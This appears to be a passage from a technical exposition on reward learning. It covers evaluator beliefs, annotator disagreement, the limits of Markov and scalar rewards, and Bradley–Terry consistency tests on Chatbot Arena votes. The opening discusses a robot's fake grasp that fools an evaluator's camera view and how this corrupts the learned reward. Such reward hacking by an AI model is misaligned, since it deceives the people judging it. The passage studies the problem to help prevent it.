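An evaluator who has doubts can give informative feedback without seeing the fake grasp clearly. If the front view of the fake grasp leads to beliefs of (0.5, 0.5), the evaluator gives feedback of 0.5, and the learner can solve 0.5 + 0.5r₂ = 0.5 to get r₂ = 0. But the learner has to know the beliefs accurately. Suppose the learner assumes beliefs of (0.9, 0.1) when the evaluator is completely fooled. The feedback is 1, so the learner solves 0.9 + 0.1r₂ = 1 and concludes that a fake grasp is worth as much as a real one.

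Even with all three views, comparisons determine only the gap in reward between a grasp and a fake grasp, so r = (1, 0) and r = (2, 1) would both fit them. This ambiguity doesn't matter if every trajectory contains one of the two. But if the hand can also stay still, for a return of 0, the comparisons don't determine whether faking a grasp is better than doing nothing. Lang and Forré can rule out this problem only when the feature strengths add up to the same total in every trajectory and every observation.

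### Covering

Nobody knows an evaluator's features and beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement to know them. A model covers the true one if, for every reward the true model allows, it has a reward that gives the same returns and the same feedback. The learner can use different features, as long as they can express everything the evaluator's features can.

For example, a learner might use the features "the hand covers the ball in the front view" and "the hand holds the ball". A real grasp has both, and a fake one has only the first. The evaluator believes that both are present in either front view, but sees from the side that the hand isn't holding the ball. With hats marking the learner's version,

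Λ̂ = [1 1; 1 0] and Ê = [1 1; 1 1; 1 0].

For a true reward of (r₁, r₂), the reward (r₂, r₁ − r₂) in the learner's model gives the same returns and feedback, so the learner's model covers the true one. The learner's model is also complete, so the feedback (1, 1, 0) leads to the single solution (0, 1), which gives the correct returns.

Lang and Forré prove that if a model is complete and covers the true model, every reward in the first model that fits the feedback gives the true returns.

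Completeness is identifiability, with Er as the data and Λr as the use. Covering is a form of reachability, because it requires that some reward in the learner's model reproduce both the true returns and the feedback. The learner that ignored beliefs shows why both conditions are necessary. Its assumption that E = Λ made its model complete, so it found a unique answer. But the answer was wrong, because no reward in that model gives both returns of (1, 0) and feedback of (1, 1). The side view would have exposed the problem, because the fake grasp would have had to be worth both 1 and 0.

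The trade-off between a narrow and a rich class applies to belief models too. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true model. In their example, a hand and a button are on a 2 × 2 grid that the evaluator sees only from below. A model that gives each arrangement its own reward for pressing is too rich. Mirror-image arrangements look the same to the evaluator, so raising the reward for one and lowering it for the other doesn't change the feedback. The evaluator doesn't care about the scene's orientation, so the learner can require that mirror images have equal rewards. This restricted model still covers the true one and has zero ambiguity.

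Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model by using the internal representations of a large AI model as features. Developers would fit a linear reward to the AI model's representation of what the evaluator saw, then apply that reward to its representation of the whole trajectory. This is most plausible when the evaluator only lacks information. If the evaluator misunderstands something they can see, the AI model's representations would have to reflect the same misunderstanding. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version, but they describe this as speculative and report no experiments.

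### Annotators with different rewards

All of this treats the evaluator as one person. Developers usually collect comparisons from many annotators, whose rewards may differ. Suppose two groups of annotators judge the paracetamol replies:

| | Half the annotators rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | ask, label, decline | decline, label, ask |
| Group 2 | label, ask, decline | decline, ask, label |

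Annotators in both groups split evenly on every pair of replies, so no number of anonymous comparisons can distinguish the groups. Yet nobody in Group 1 ranks quoting the label last, while nobody in Group 2 ranks asking last.

Choices between two responses generally aren't enough to identify the types of annotator in a mixed population. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, credit this result to *Direct preference optimization with unobserved preference heterogeneity* (2025), by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say that identification requires rankings of three or more responses.

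In the example, rankings are also sufficient. If every annotator has a fixed ranking of the three replies, the share of annotators who give each ranking is the share of that type. But if annotators are inconsistent, rankings can be ambiguous too. A population in which everyone ranks at random produces the same anonymous rankings as one divided evenly among six fixed types.

Saravanan and colleagues work out what a single comparison leaves open. If 73% of answers favour asking over quoting the label, at least three explanations are possible:

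- Every annotator chooses asking 73% of the time.
- 73% of annotators always choose asking and 27% never do.
- 46% of annotators prefer asking, and the other 54% have no preference and guess.

These call for different responses. Developers might average out the inconsistency, give different people different answers, or stop forcing a choice.

Asking each annotator the same question twice separates inconsistency from lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues code the two answers as +1 and −1 and measure lasting disagreement by τ, the variance between annotators in their average answer. They prove that τ/2 equals the rate at which two different annotators disagree minus the rate at which one annotator gives two different answers. In the first explanation both rates are 39%, so τ = 0. In the second the rates are 39% and 0%, so τ is about 0.79. Letting annotators express no preference reveals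 how many of them are guessing.

In simulations, a rule that used only anonymous choices picked the right response little more often than chance, while one that also used repeated answers and a no-preference option picked it reliably. However, these simulations matched the theory's assumptions, including that an annotator's two answers to the same question are independent. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem to have a firmer preference than they do.

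To learn whether the annotators who prefer asking also agree about other prompts, developers need to know which answers came from the same person, which repeating one question doesn't show. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without knowing this, no method that minimises an average loss, as most practical methods do, can reliably estimate how much reward gaps vary between people. Pairs of choices by the same person are enough to get around this result.

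Strong assumptions can sometimes replace this information. In a toy experiment from *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), a learner recovered the separate preferences of two annotators without knowing which annotator had made each choice. But the experimenters had given it the correct model of how the two annotators chose, which developers working with real annotators would not have.

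## Which behaviours a reward function can express

Some behaviours would be out of reach even if data were no obstacle and a developer could choose any reward function, with no limit on the number of parameters. For example, as we have seen, no finite reward makes a chatbot trained with a KL penalty ask for the child's weight every time. Without the penalty, an agent maximises its expected return, and the limits come instead from using a Markov reward, in which the reward for a step can depend only on that step and not on what happened before it.

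### What it means to express a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward function that conveys it to an agent. They consider three kinds of task:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** A reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies have the same return and every other policy has a lower one.
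- **An ordering of policies.** The returns of the policies must match the ordering, which can include ties and can leave some pairs unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** The same must hold for the returns of trajectories of some fixed length.

They also study a looser version of the first kind, in which the acceptable policies can have different returns as long as each one has a higher return than every unacceptable policy. They consider only deterministic policies and treat γ as part of the environment.

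If a task were a single deterministic policy, a reward function could express every task by rewarding exactly what the policy does. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead define a task as an ordering of all policies, because training often stops short of the best one. Specifying only a robot's quickest route to a goal, for example, leaves open whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still.

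### Exactly one of each action

A hypothetical program writes a two-question quiz, with a history question followed by a science question. For each question, it decides whether the correct answer will be "true" or "false". The designer wants one of each, in either order. The state records only which question the program is writing.

No Markov reward expresses this task. Suppose that "true, false" and "false, true" are both optimal. Since the first policy is optimal, "true" is an optimal choice for the history question and "false" for the science question. Since the second is optimal, the reverse also holds, so both choices are optimal for both questions. Any policy that makes an optimal choice in every state is itself optimal, so "true, true" and "false, false" are optimal too.

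The looser criterion doesn't help. Each policy's return is the reward for its history answer plus γ times the reward for its science answer, so

J(true, false) + J(false, true) = J(true, true) + J(false, false).

The two mixed policies therefore can't both beat the two uniform ones. Using an abstract version of this problem with two states and two actions, Abel and colleagues show that this is still true with a different γ or transition rule.

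The looser criterion does make a difference if only "false, false" is unacceptable. If the other three policies had equal returns, "false, false" would have the same return, by the equation above. But if "true" earns more than "false" on both questions, "false, false" has the lowest return.

Another inexpressible task is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the agent can start in any cell, a reward function that made all four directions acceptable would have to make each of them optimal in every cell, so an agent that kept changing direction would do just as well. Reward models that score one response at a time have the same limitation across conversations. For example, no set of scores for individual responses can express that a company would accept a chatbot that recommends brand A to everyone, or one that recommends brand B to everyone,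 but not one that recommends different brands to different customers.

A Markov reward also can't require randomness. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns, a player should choose each move with probability one third. The expected reward of this policy is the average of the rewards for the three moves, so the policy can be optimal only if those rewards are equal. In that case, always playing rock is optimal too. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty can make the random policy the unique best one, but only by changing the objective.

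### Testing whether a task is expressible

A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state. Each weight is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later times discounted. A designer who knows how the environment works can compute these weights and write a task as a list of linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards.

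Abel and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, to test whether a reward function can express a task, given as a set of acceptable policies. The program finds rewards that give the acceptable policies equal returns and make every competing policy worse by at least ε, with ε as large as possible. The rewards express the task if the largest ε is positive, and otherwise no reward function does.

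In the quiz, let v be the return of each mixed policy. The program then requires v ≥ J(true, true) + ε and v ≥ J(false, false) + ε. The returns of the two uniform policies also add up to 2v, so adding the inequalities gives 2v ≥ 2v + 2ε. So ε can't be positive, and the program correctly finds that the task is inexpressible.

With n states and k actions there are kⁿ deterministic policies, too many to compare in a large environment. The program needs to check only the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This works because any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its return. A path that starts from an unacceptable policy must eventually enter the acceptable set, and the policy just before it enters is one the program has checked. That policy is worse than every acceptable policy,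 and the starting policy is no better. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each differs from only eight others in a single state.

The time needed to decide whether some reward function satisfies a list of comparisons between policies grows polynomially with the size of the problem if rewards can be any real number. If rewards must be 0 or 1, the problem is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

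To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, which by default had four states, three actions and γ = 0.95. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the looser criterion allowed noticeably more of them than the strict one. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew larger and, most strikingly, as the acceptable policies became less alike, because dissimilar policies can be recombined in more ways and each recombination has to be acceptable too. The researchers caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose. The sets were also drawn at random rather than chosen for a purpose, so the results don't measure how often tasks people actually want are inexpressible.

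They also used the program to design a reward for a 4 × 3 grid with a goal and a fire, where 35% of moves slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, they steered at right angles to the intended direction and relied on slips to make progress. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies using the designed reward. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour.

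A designer who can list the acceptable policies has little need to learn a reward, so the linear program is mainly useful for showing which tasks no reward function can express.

### One reward for several environments

A task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward function expresses it in both. In the proof by Abel and colleagues, the agent has to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent in its current state and action 2 moves it to the other, so an agent doing the task ends up staying in the first state. In the other environment the effects are swapped, so the agent ends up staying in the second. A reward that depends only on the state can favour only one of the two states, so it can't express the task in both environments.

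A reward of 1 for each correct action would solve that problem, but Abel and colleagues suspect that rewards for actions have similar limits. The quiz shows that they do. Suppose the designer ranks "true, false" above "true, true" and "false, false", and considers those two equally good. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.9 for "true" in history and 1 for "false" in science expresses this ordering. If half of the players leave after the history question, the expected science reward halves, so the history reward would have to fall to 0.45 to keep the tie. No single reward for states and actions expresses the ordering both when everyone stays and when half leave, although a reward that also depended on whether the player left could.

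A learned reward can therefore fail in a new environment even if it was exactly right in the old one. More data from the old environment wouldn't help, and adding data from the new one would reveal the conflict between the two but not resolve it.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

The examples so far are somewhat artificial. Skalse and Abate look at three classes of task that people plausibly want, and find that Markov rewards can't express most of the tasks in each class.

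The first class combines several objectives. Suppose one reward measures how helpful a chatbot is and another how cautious it is. Always answering scores (1, 0), always declining scores (0, 1), and tossing a coin between them scores (0.5, 0.5) on average. A designer who judges each policy by its worse score would prefer the coin toss. But under any single reward function, the coin toss's return is the average of the other two, so it can't exceed both.

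Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward reproduces an ordering of policies based on several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards also reproduces it. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express the goal of maximising the lowest score, satisfying as many thresholds as possible, maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another, or giving one reward absolute priority. The only exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a constraint that every policy satisfies. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining the preferences of several people.

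The second class involves risk aversion. We might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this preference with a concave utility function, under which each additional unit is worth less than the last. Suppose a total return of 1 has a utility of 1, a total return of 2 has a utility of 1.5, and there is no discounting. If an agent can earn 1 at each of two steps, earning 1 at the second step should add 1 to its utility if it earned nothing at the first, and 0.5 if it earned 1. A Markov reward has to give the second step's earnings the same value in both cases.

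Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns differ only by a scale factor and a constant. So no Markov reward can preserve the order of the returns while making high returns count for less. This limit helps with identifiability, because the order of all conceivable trajectories would determine, up to scale, how far apart their returns are. Comparisons in a real environment provide less information, since most conceivable trajectories never occur there.

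The theorem can fail if we consider only the trajectories that are possible in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, for example, there is only one path to each state, so the state reveals everything that happened before it. Skalse and Abate reply that building a risk-averse reward this way requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the same reward would produce different behaviour in other environments.

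The third class, called modal tasks, depends on what an agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". A reward function can express such a task in any one environment, for instance by penalising every state from which the agent cannot return. But no single reward function expresses the task in all environments, unless the modal part makes no real difference. For example, an agent might be allowed to delete a file only if somebody could restore it. A reward that correctly allows deletion while the backup system works would be wrong after the system breaks, even though the agent's action and the list of files might be the same.

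These results concern expressing a whole ordering exactly. A designer who needs only a good policy might find a Markov reward that comes close enough. Skalse and Abate leave open how much return such an approximation could lose.

### Vector rewards

One response is to give the agent several rewards and a minimum return for each. In the quiz, each "true" answer could earn 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, with γ = 0.9. If the minimum returns are 0.5 and −1.5, "false, false" falls below the first minimum with a return of 0, and "true, true" falls below the second with −1.9. The two policies that give one "true" and one "false" answer meet both minimums.

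*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows when this is possible. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its discounted counts of each action in each state. A single reward with a minimum return divides this space with one flat boundary. Such a boundary can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if and only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same counts as a mixture of unacceptable ones. No such boundary exists for the quiz, because an even mixture of the two mixed policies has the same counts as an even mixture of the two uniform ones.

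Each additional reward adds a boundary. Miura shows that, with enough rewards, the designer can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones if and only if no unacceptable policy has the same counts as a mixture of acceptable ones. Deterministic policies always meet this condition, provided that no acceptable policy has the same counts as an unacceptable one. The designer never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies, though there can be a huge number of those.

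Vector rewards can also require randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, if each move earns one point of its own reward and each reward must average at least 1/3 per round, the only acceptable policy plays all three moves equally often. But vector rewards can't rule out a random mix of policies they accept. If always playing rock and always playing paper are both acceptable, so is choosing between them by coin toss, because it meets every minimum that they both meet.

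Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, and find none that is both much more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimise. They also point out that many reward-learning methods implicitly assume a Markov reward. If people's preferences can't be expressed in that form, such a method still returns a reward function, but one that can't represent those preferences correctly.

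### The defence of scalar reward

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number. Many of the apparent counterexamples depend on what the state leaves out. For example, if the state in the quiz also recorded the first answer, a reward of 1 for a different second answer would express the task.

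Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask exactly what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They represent a goal as preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. The first four of their five axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern:

1. **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
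2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Cyclic preferences break this axiom.
3. **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
4. **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same step t to the start of A and B multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

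The first four axioms give every history h a utility u(h). The designer could then define the reward for a step as the amount that step adds to the utility of the history before it. This already makes the return a sum of single numbers, but calculating each reward may require remembering the entire history.

The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. Let A be any history, let B be the empty history, and set the utility of the empty history to 0. The axiom then says that

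u(t followed by A) − u(t) = γ(t) · u(A).

Writing r(t) for u(t) gives u(t followed by A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A), the usual formula for a discounted return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward of this kind represents them. The reward is then unique up to scale. Potential shaping is ruled out because the preferences rank histories of every length, including the empty one. Comparisons of fragments determined the level of the reward for the same reason.

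The axioms help to separate the counterexamples that a richer state can fix from those it can't.

| Task | What it conflicts with | Would a richer state help? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a particular action in a state the policy never visits | The assumption that only what happens matters | No |
| Exactly one "true" answer, or always the same direction | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes, if it records earlier actions |
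| Diminishing value of total return | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes, if it records the return so far |
| Always be able to return to the start | The assumption that goals don't depend on the environment's rules | Yes, if it records what is possible |
| Maximise one average subject to a limit on another | Independence and continuity | No |
| Maximise the lowest of several averages, or play each move a third of the time | Independence | No |
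| Put safety before everything else | Continuity | No |

Bowling and colleagues diagnose the problems with expressing unvisited states, the one-of-each task, risk and constraints through a reward function. In the quiz, the better answer to the science question is the opposite of the previous answer. Temporal γ-indifference rules this out, because an earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse which one is better.

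Constraints can also violate independence. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to be as useful as possible while causing complaints in at most 10% of conversations. Chatbot A has a usefulness of 1 and causes no complaints. Chatbot B has a usefulness of 3 but causes complaints in 20% of conversations, so the company prefers A. If a third chatbot, with a usefulness of 0 and no complaints, handles half of all conversations, the company prefers to use B for the other half. That mixture causes complaints in only 10% of conversations, which is within the limit, and has an average usefulness of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the mixture with A.

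A defender of the reward hypothesis can call such a goal irrational, since the company's choice between A and B depends on conversations that neither chatbot takes part in. But real regulations often limit an average rate, and a company has to comply with them whether or not they satisfy an axiom.

No finite penalty in a scalar reward can give safety absolute priority. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. With a penalty of a million, an agent would still accept a one-in-ten-million risk of that outcome to gain 1. Building on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, they show that dropping the continuity axiom leads to rewards with several components, compared in order of priority. The agent maximises safety first and uses the other reward only to break ties.

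An agent that considers usefulness only to break ties in risk will ignore usefulness altogether if every available action carries a slightly different risk. Most people accept tiny risks for ordinary benefits, so many goals that sound absolute may satisfy continuity.

Bowling and colleagues also answer the objection that people's choices often violate the axioms. They distinguish the goals people have from the way they behave in pursuing them, so irrational behaviour doesn't show that the goals are irrational. This distinction works as a defence of the reward hypothesis, but is less useful to a developer who has to infer the goals from the behaviour.

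Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. Asking whether reward is enough is then like asking what a language can express, and the answer depends on which meanings one wants to express. They note that Bowling and colleagues had to choose how preferences between histories determine preferences between policies, and could have chosen differently.

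### What a richer state costs

Adding memory to the state lets a reward function express more tasks but leaves more of the reward to be determined from data. Cao and colleagues showed that demonstrations by a maximum-entropy expert leave one free number per state, which means 100 free numbers in a grid of 100 cells. If the reward can also depend on the last five moves, each in one of four directions, then each cell has 1,024 possible memories and the grid has up to 102,400 free numbers.

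A reward machine is a finite set of nodes with rules for moving between them, and the reward for a step depends on the current node. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* describes the machine's role as storing just enough memory to make the reward Markov again.

The paper, published in 2025, also introduces machines with random rewards, because standard machines can give only fixed rewards. For the quiz, a machine needs one node for the start, one for a first answer of "true" and one for a first answer of "false".

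A learner usually can't see which node a demonstrator's reward machine is in. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer the nodes from behaviour. They assume the learner sees a label for each state, such as the room a robot is in, and knows how the demonstrator acts after every sequence of labels up to some length. If the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two different sequences, those sequences must lead to different nodes. The reverse doesn't hold, since two nodes can produce the same behaviour.

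Shehab and colleagues prove that if the sequences are long enough, their method finds a reward machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one after every sequence of labels. The required length is finite, but calculating it needs an upper limit on the number of nodes. Even then, the learner can't distinguish between machines that lead to the same behaviour in that environment. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) considers a harder version of the problem, in which the learner doesn't see the labels either.

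Reward models for language take the whole prompt and response as input, which is the richest state possible. With unlimited parameters, they could express any ordering of the complete responses to a prompt, including one that requires exactly one "true" answer in a quiz. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and people can compare almost none of them. The scores of the rest depend on how the model generalises from the few that people have judged.

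## Which preferences a single score can represent

Giving each response a single score can represent any ranking of the responses to a prompt, but not every set of percentages found in comparison data. Each percentage is how often one response in a pair was chosen over the other, and the model predicts it from the gap between their scores. Three responses form three pairs but have only two independent gaps, so any two of the predicted percentages determine the third. With ten responses, nine independent gaps determine all 45 predicted percentages.

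### The cycle test

Let ℓ(i, j) be the log-odds of choosing response i over response j, meaning the logarithm of the share of people who choose i divided by the share who choose j. Under the Bradley–Terry model, ℓ(i, j) is the gap r(i) − r(j). Around a loop of three responses, the scores cancel:

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

The same happens in a loop of any length, so a single loop with a nonzero sum shows that no scores fit.

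To prove the converse, stated earlier for connected comparison graphs, Xing constructs the scores. Xing gives one response a score of 0 and scores each of the others by adding up the log-odds along a path from it to the first. Every path gives the same total, because otherwise going out along one and back along another would make a loop with a nonzero sum. If people have compared i with j, one path from i goes directly to j and then on to the first response, so r(i) = ℓ(i, j) + r(j), and the two scores differ by the log-odds, as required.

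Adding log-odds means multiplying odds. If 60% of people prefer A to B (odds of 1.5) and 75% prefer B to C (odds of 3), the odds of A over C must be 4.5, so 82% must prefer A to C. Any other figure fails the test, even one that agrees with the ranking A, B, C.

The test is therefore stricter than transitivity. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) sets out three versions of transitivity for percentages. Suppose majorities prefer A to B and B to C. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that at least half of people prefer A to C. The moderate version requires that share to be at least as large as the smaller of the two majorities, and the strong version requires it to be at least as large as the larger one.

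| People who prefer A to C | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Bradley–Terry scores fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 78% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 70% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 55% | Yes | No | No | No |
| 40% | No | No | No | No |

If the percentage is a symmetric, rising function of the gap between two scores, strong transitivity holds. Replacing the logistic curve with another curve of this kind could therefore produce the 78% row, but none could produce the 70% row.

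A developer who needs only a ranking can tolerate most of these failures. In every row but the last, some set of scores puts A, B and C in the order the majorities favour, though training may not find those scores.

### Winners and losers drawn independently

Preference datasets usually store each comparison as a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, use this format to state when scores exist. Suppose that, for a given prompt, one process draws the winner y with probability p₊(y) and another independently draws the loser y′ with probability p₋(y′). The odds of y beating y′ are then

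p₊(y)p₋(y′) / (p₊(y′)p₋(y)),

and the scores r(y) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)) fit them exactly.

For example, suppose 60% of winning responses ask for the child's weight, 30% quote the label and 10% decline, while the shares among losing responses are 20%, 30% and 50%. The odds of asking over quoting are (0.6 × 0.3)/(0.3 × 0.2) = 3, and the odds of quoting over declining are 5. The odds of asking over declining are 15, which is 3 × 5, as the cycle test requires.

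Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse. Whenever scores fit a set of preferences, some independent process would produce the same preferences, though the actual data need not have come from such a process. For example, suppose contractors compare quoting the label with each of the other two replies but never compare those two with each other. Knowing the winner then often reveals the loser, so the process is not independent, but scores still fit because the comparisons contain no loop.

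Developers commonly make preference data by correcting a flawed reply, such as one with a wrong dose, and recording the corrected version as the winner. Each winner then depends on its own loser, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit. Developers could avoid this dependence by drawing winners from a "good" text generator and losers from a separate "bad" one, but the score would then measure whatever distinguishes the two generators. If the good one wrote longer replies, length would raise the score even if nobody valued it.

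### What training recovers when no scores fit

Developers can minimise the Bradley–Terry loss whether or not the data pass the cycle test. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted percentages, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the set of preferences that is closest to people's real ones, by this measure, among those that scores can represent.

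They checked this with two sets of simulated preferences over 16 items. Giving each item a single score could represent the first set exactly but not the second, although both had the same projection. With about 131,000 comparisons, the learned scores came close to the shared target for both sets, but the predicted percentages were still off by an average of 6.6 points for the second set, compared with 2.8 for the first.

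The projection can change the ranking. In Xing's example, which appeared earlier in the form of percentages, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the log-odds are

ℓ(A, B) = ε, ℓ(A, C) = ε, ℓ(B, C) = 5ε,

for some small positive ε. The path from A to C through B adds up to 6ε, while the direct comparison gives ε, so the loop is off by 5ε.

For small log-odds, the Bradley–Terry fit is nearly the same as a least-squares fit. If people compare the three pairs equally often, the fit spreads the discrepancy evenly, changing each gap by 5ε/3:

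- The gap between A and B falls from ε to −2ε/3.
- The gap between B and C falls from 5ε to 10ε/3.
- The gap between A and C rises from ε to 8ε/3.

With C at 0, A scores 8ε/3 and B scores 10ε/3, so B ranks first. At ε = 0.4, the exact fit predicts that 47% of people prefer A to B, but 60% do. The model can represent scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, which would get every majority right. Training does not produce these scores because they predict the percentages less accurately overall.

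How often people compare each pair affects the result, because the fit changes the gap less for pairs with more data. If people compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would rank first again. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out more generally in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons still depends on the policy that wrote the responses. The one-feature model had a similar weakness because it had too few parameters, but here the weakness occurs even though the scores can take any values.

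### Close calls and hidden flaws

Xing's explanation for such inconsistent percentages, uneven attention, draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information. If gathering information about a pair costs κ per unit, the theory leads to log-odds of the form

ℓ = η + βΔ,

where Δ is the true difference in reward, β = 1/κ measures attention, and η is a default tendency to choose one response regardless of its merits. Xing lets η also cover the effects of order and format, and treats the formula as an assumption that the theory motivates but does not strictly imply.

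In the A, B, C example, there are no defaults, and attention is ε for A and B, ε/2 for A and C, and 5ε for B and C. People are ten times as attentive to the difference between B and C as to the difference between A and C, so the majority is larger for B and C even though the true gap between them is smaller.

The formula separates two reasons for a nearly even vote. Two replies might word the same correct dose differently, with Δ = 0.2 and β = 1. Or one reply might mistakenly use the child's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, with Δ = 4 and β = 0.05 because few people check the units. Xing calls the first comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". Both have log-odds of 0.2, so 55% of people choose the better reply, and a Bradley–Terry model infers the same small gap in both cases.

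More labels help only with finding out which reply is better, and only slowly. Xing shows that if there are no defaults and the learner knows β, getting the order right with at least 95% probability takes at least 3.24/(βΔ)² labels, which is 81 for either pair of replies. Halving attention quadruples this minimum, and no number of labels is enough if there is no attention.

These results pose a problem for methods that choose which comparisons to collect. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative about the reward gap when the vote is evenly split. But if nobody notices the relevant difference, people guess and the vote splits evenly, so the labels contain no information about the reward. A method that seeks out even splits could use up its labeling budget on these pairs.

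The choices themselves cannot show which explanation is right. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the log-odds are about 0.4, and all of these fit:

| Explanation | True gap Δ | Attention β | Default η | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A is much better, but few people notice | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B is better, but A has a more familiar format | −1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

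Comparing more pairs does not help, since each pair adds one observed percentage and two new unknowns, so rewards in any order can fit the data. For any rewards and levels of attention, Xing sets the defaults to η = ℓ − βΔ, which reproduces the data exactly. A larger network would face the same ambiguity. With a Bayesian prior, a learner could choose among the explanations, but the choice would come from the prior. This is a milder form of the problem of unknown planners, in which the learner knows the formula for people's choices but still can't separate the formula's parts.

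### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

The cycle test is easy to apply, even though attention may be unobservable. Xing began with 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 language models, excluded ties (31% of votes), kept the pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and took the largest connected group. This left 74 pairs among the 32 models, with the 15,001 votes mentioned earlier. Scores for 32 models have 31 independent gaps, so the 74 pairs gave 43 independent loops to test.

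Sampling error alone keeps the log-odds around a loop from summing to zero. To measure this effect, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores, used them to simulate the votes 2,000 times, and calculated the cyclic share of the variation in log-odds each time. The simulated share averaged 2.5%, the noise figure given earlier, and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of simulations. The observed share of 4.2% is therefore larger than sampling error alone would usually produce.

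Replacing the observed percentages with the best-fitting scores loses only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, out of a possible one bit, or about 0.0013 after correcting for sampling error. The loss beyond what noise would explain stayed significant when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair. It weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side, and disappeared when Xing also included pairs with fewer votes.

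The evidence that attention causes the cycles is even weaker. Coding prompts had the largest excess, with a cyclic share of 8.1% against 4.5% from noise, and Xing notes that code is hard to evaluate. But that difference was not significant (p = 0.088), and mathematical prompts, which can also be hard to check, had no excess.

The study also scores whole language models, whereas a reward model scores single responses. Pooling prompts can hide cycles or create them, so the small overall effect doesn't rule out large inconsistencies on particular prompts.

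### What response times and gaze could add

A learner needs some measurement besides the choice to separate attention from reward. Xing looked at an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known. Participants' sensitivity to the same gap differed by a factor of six.

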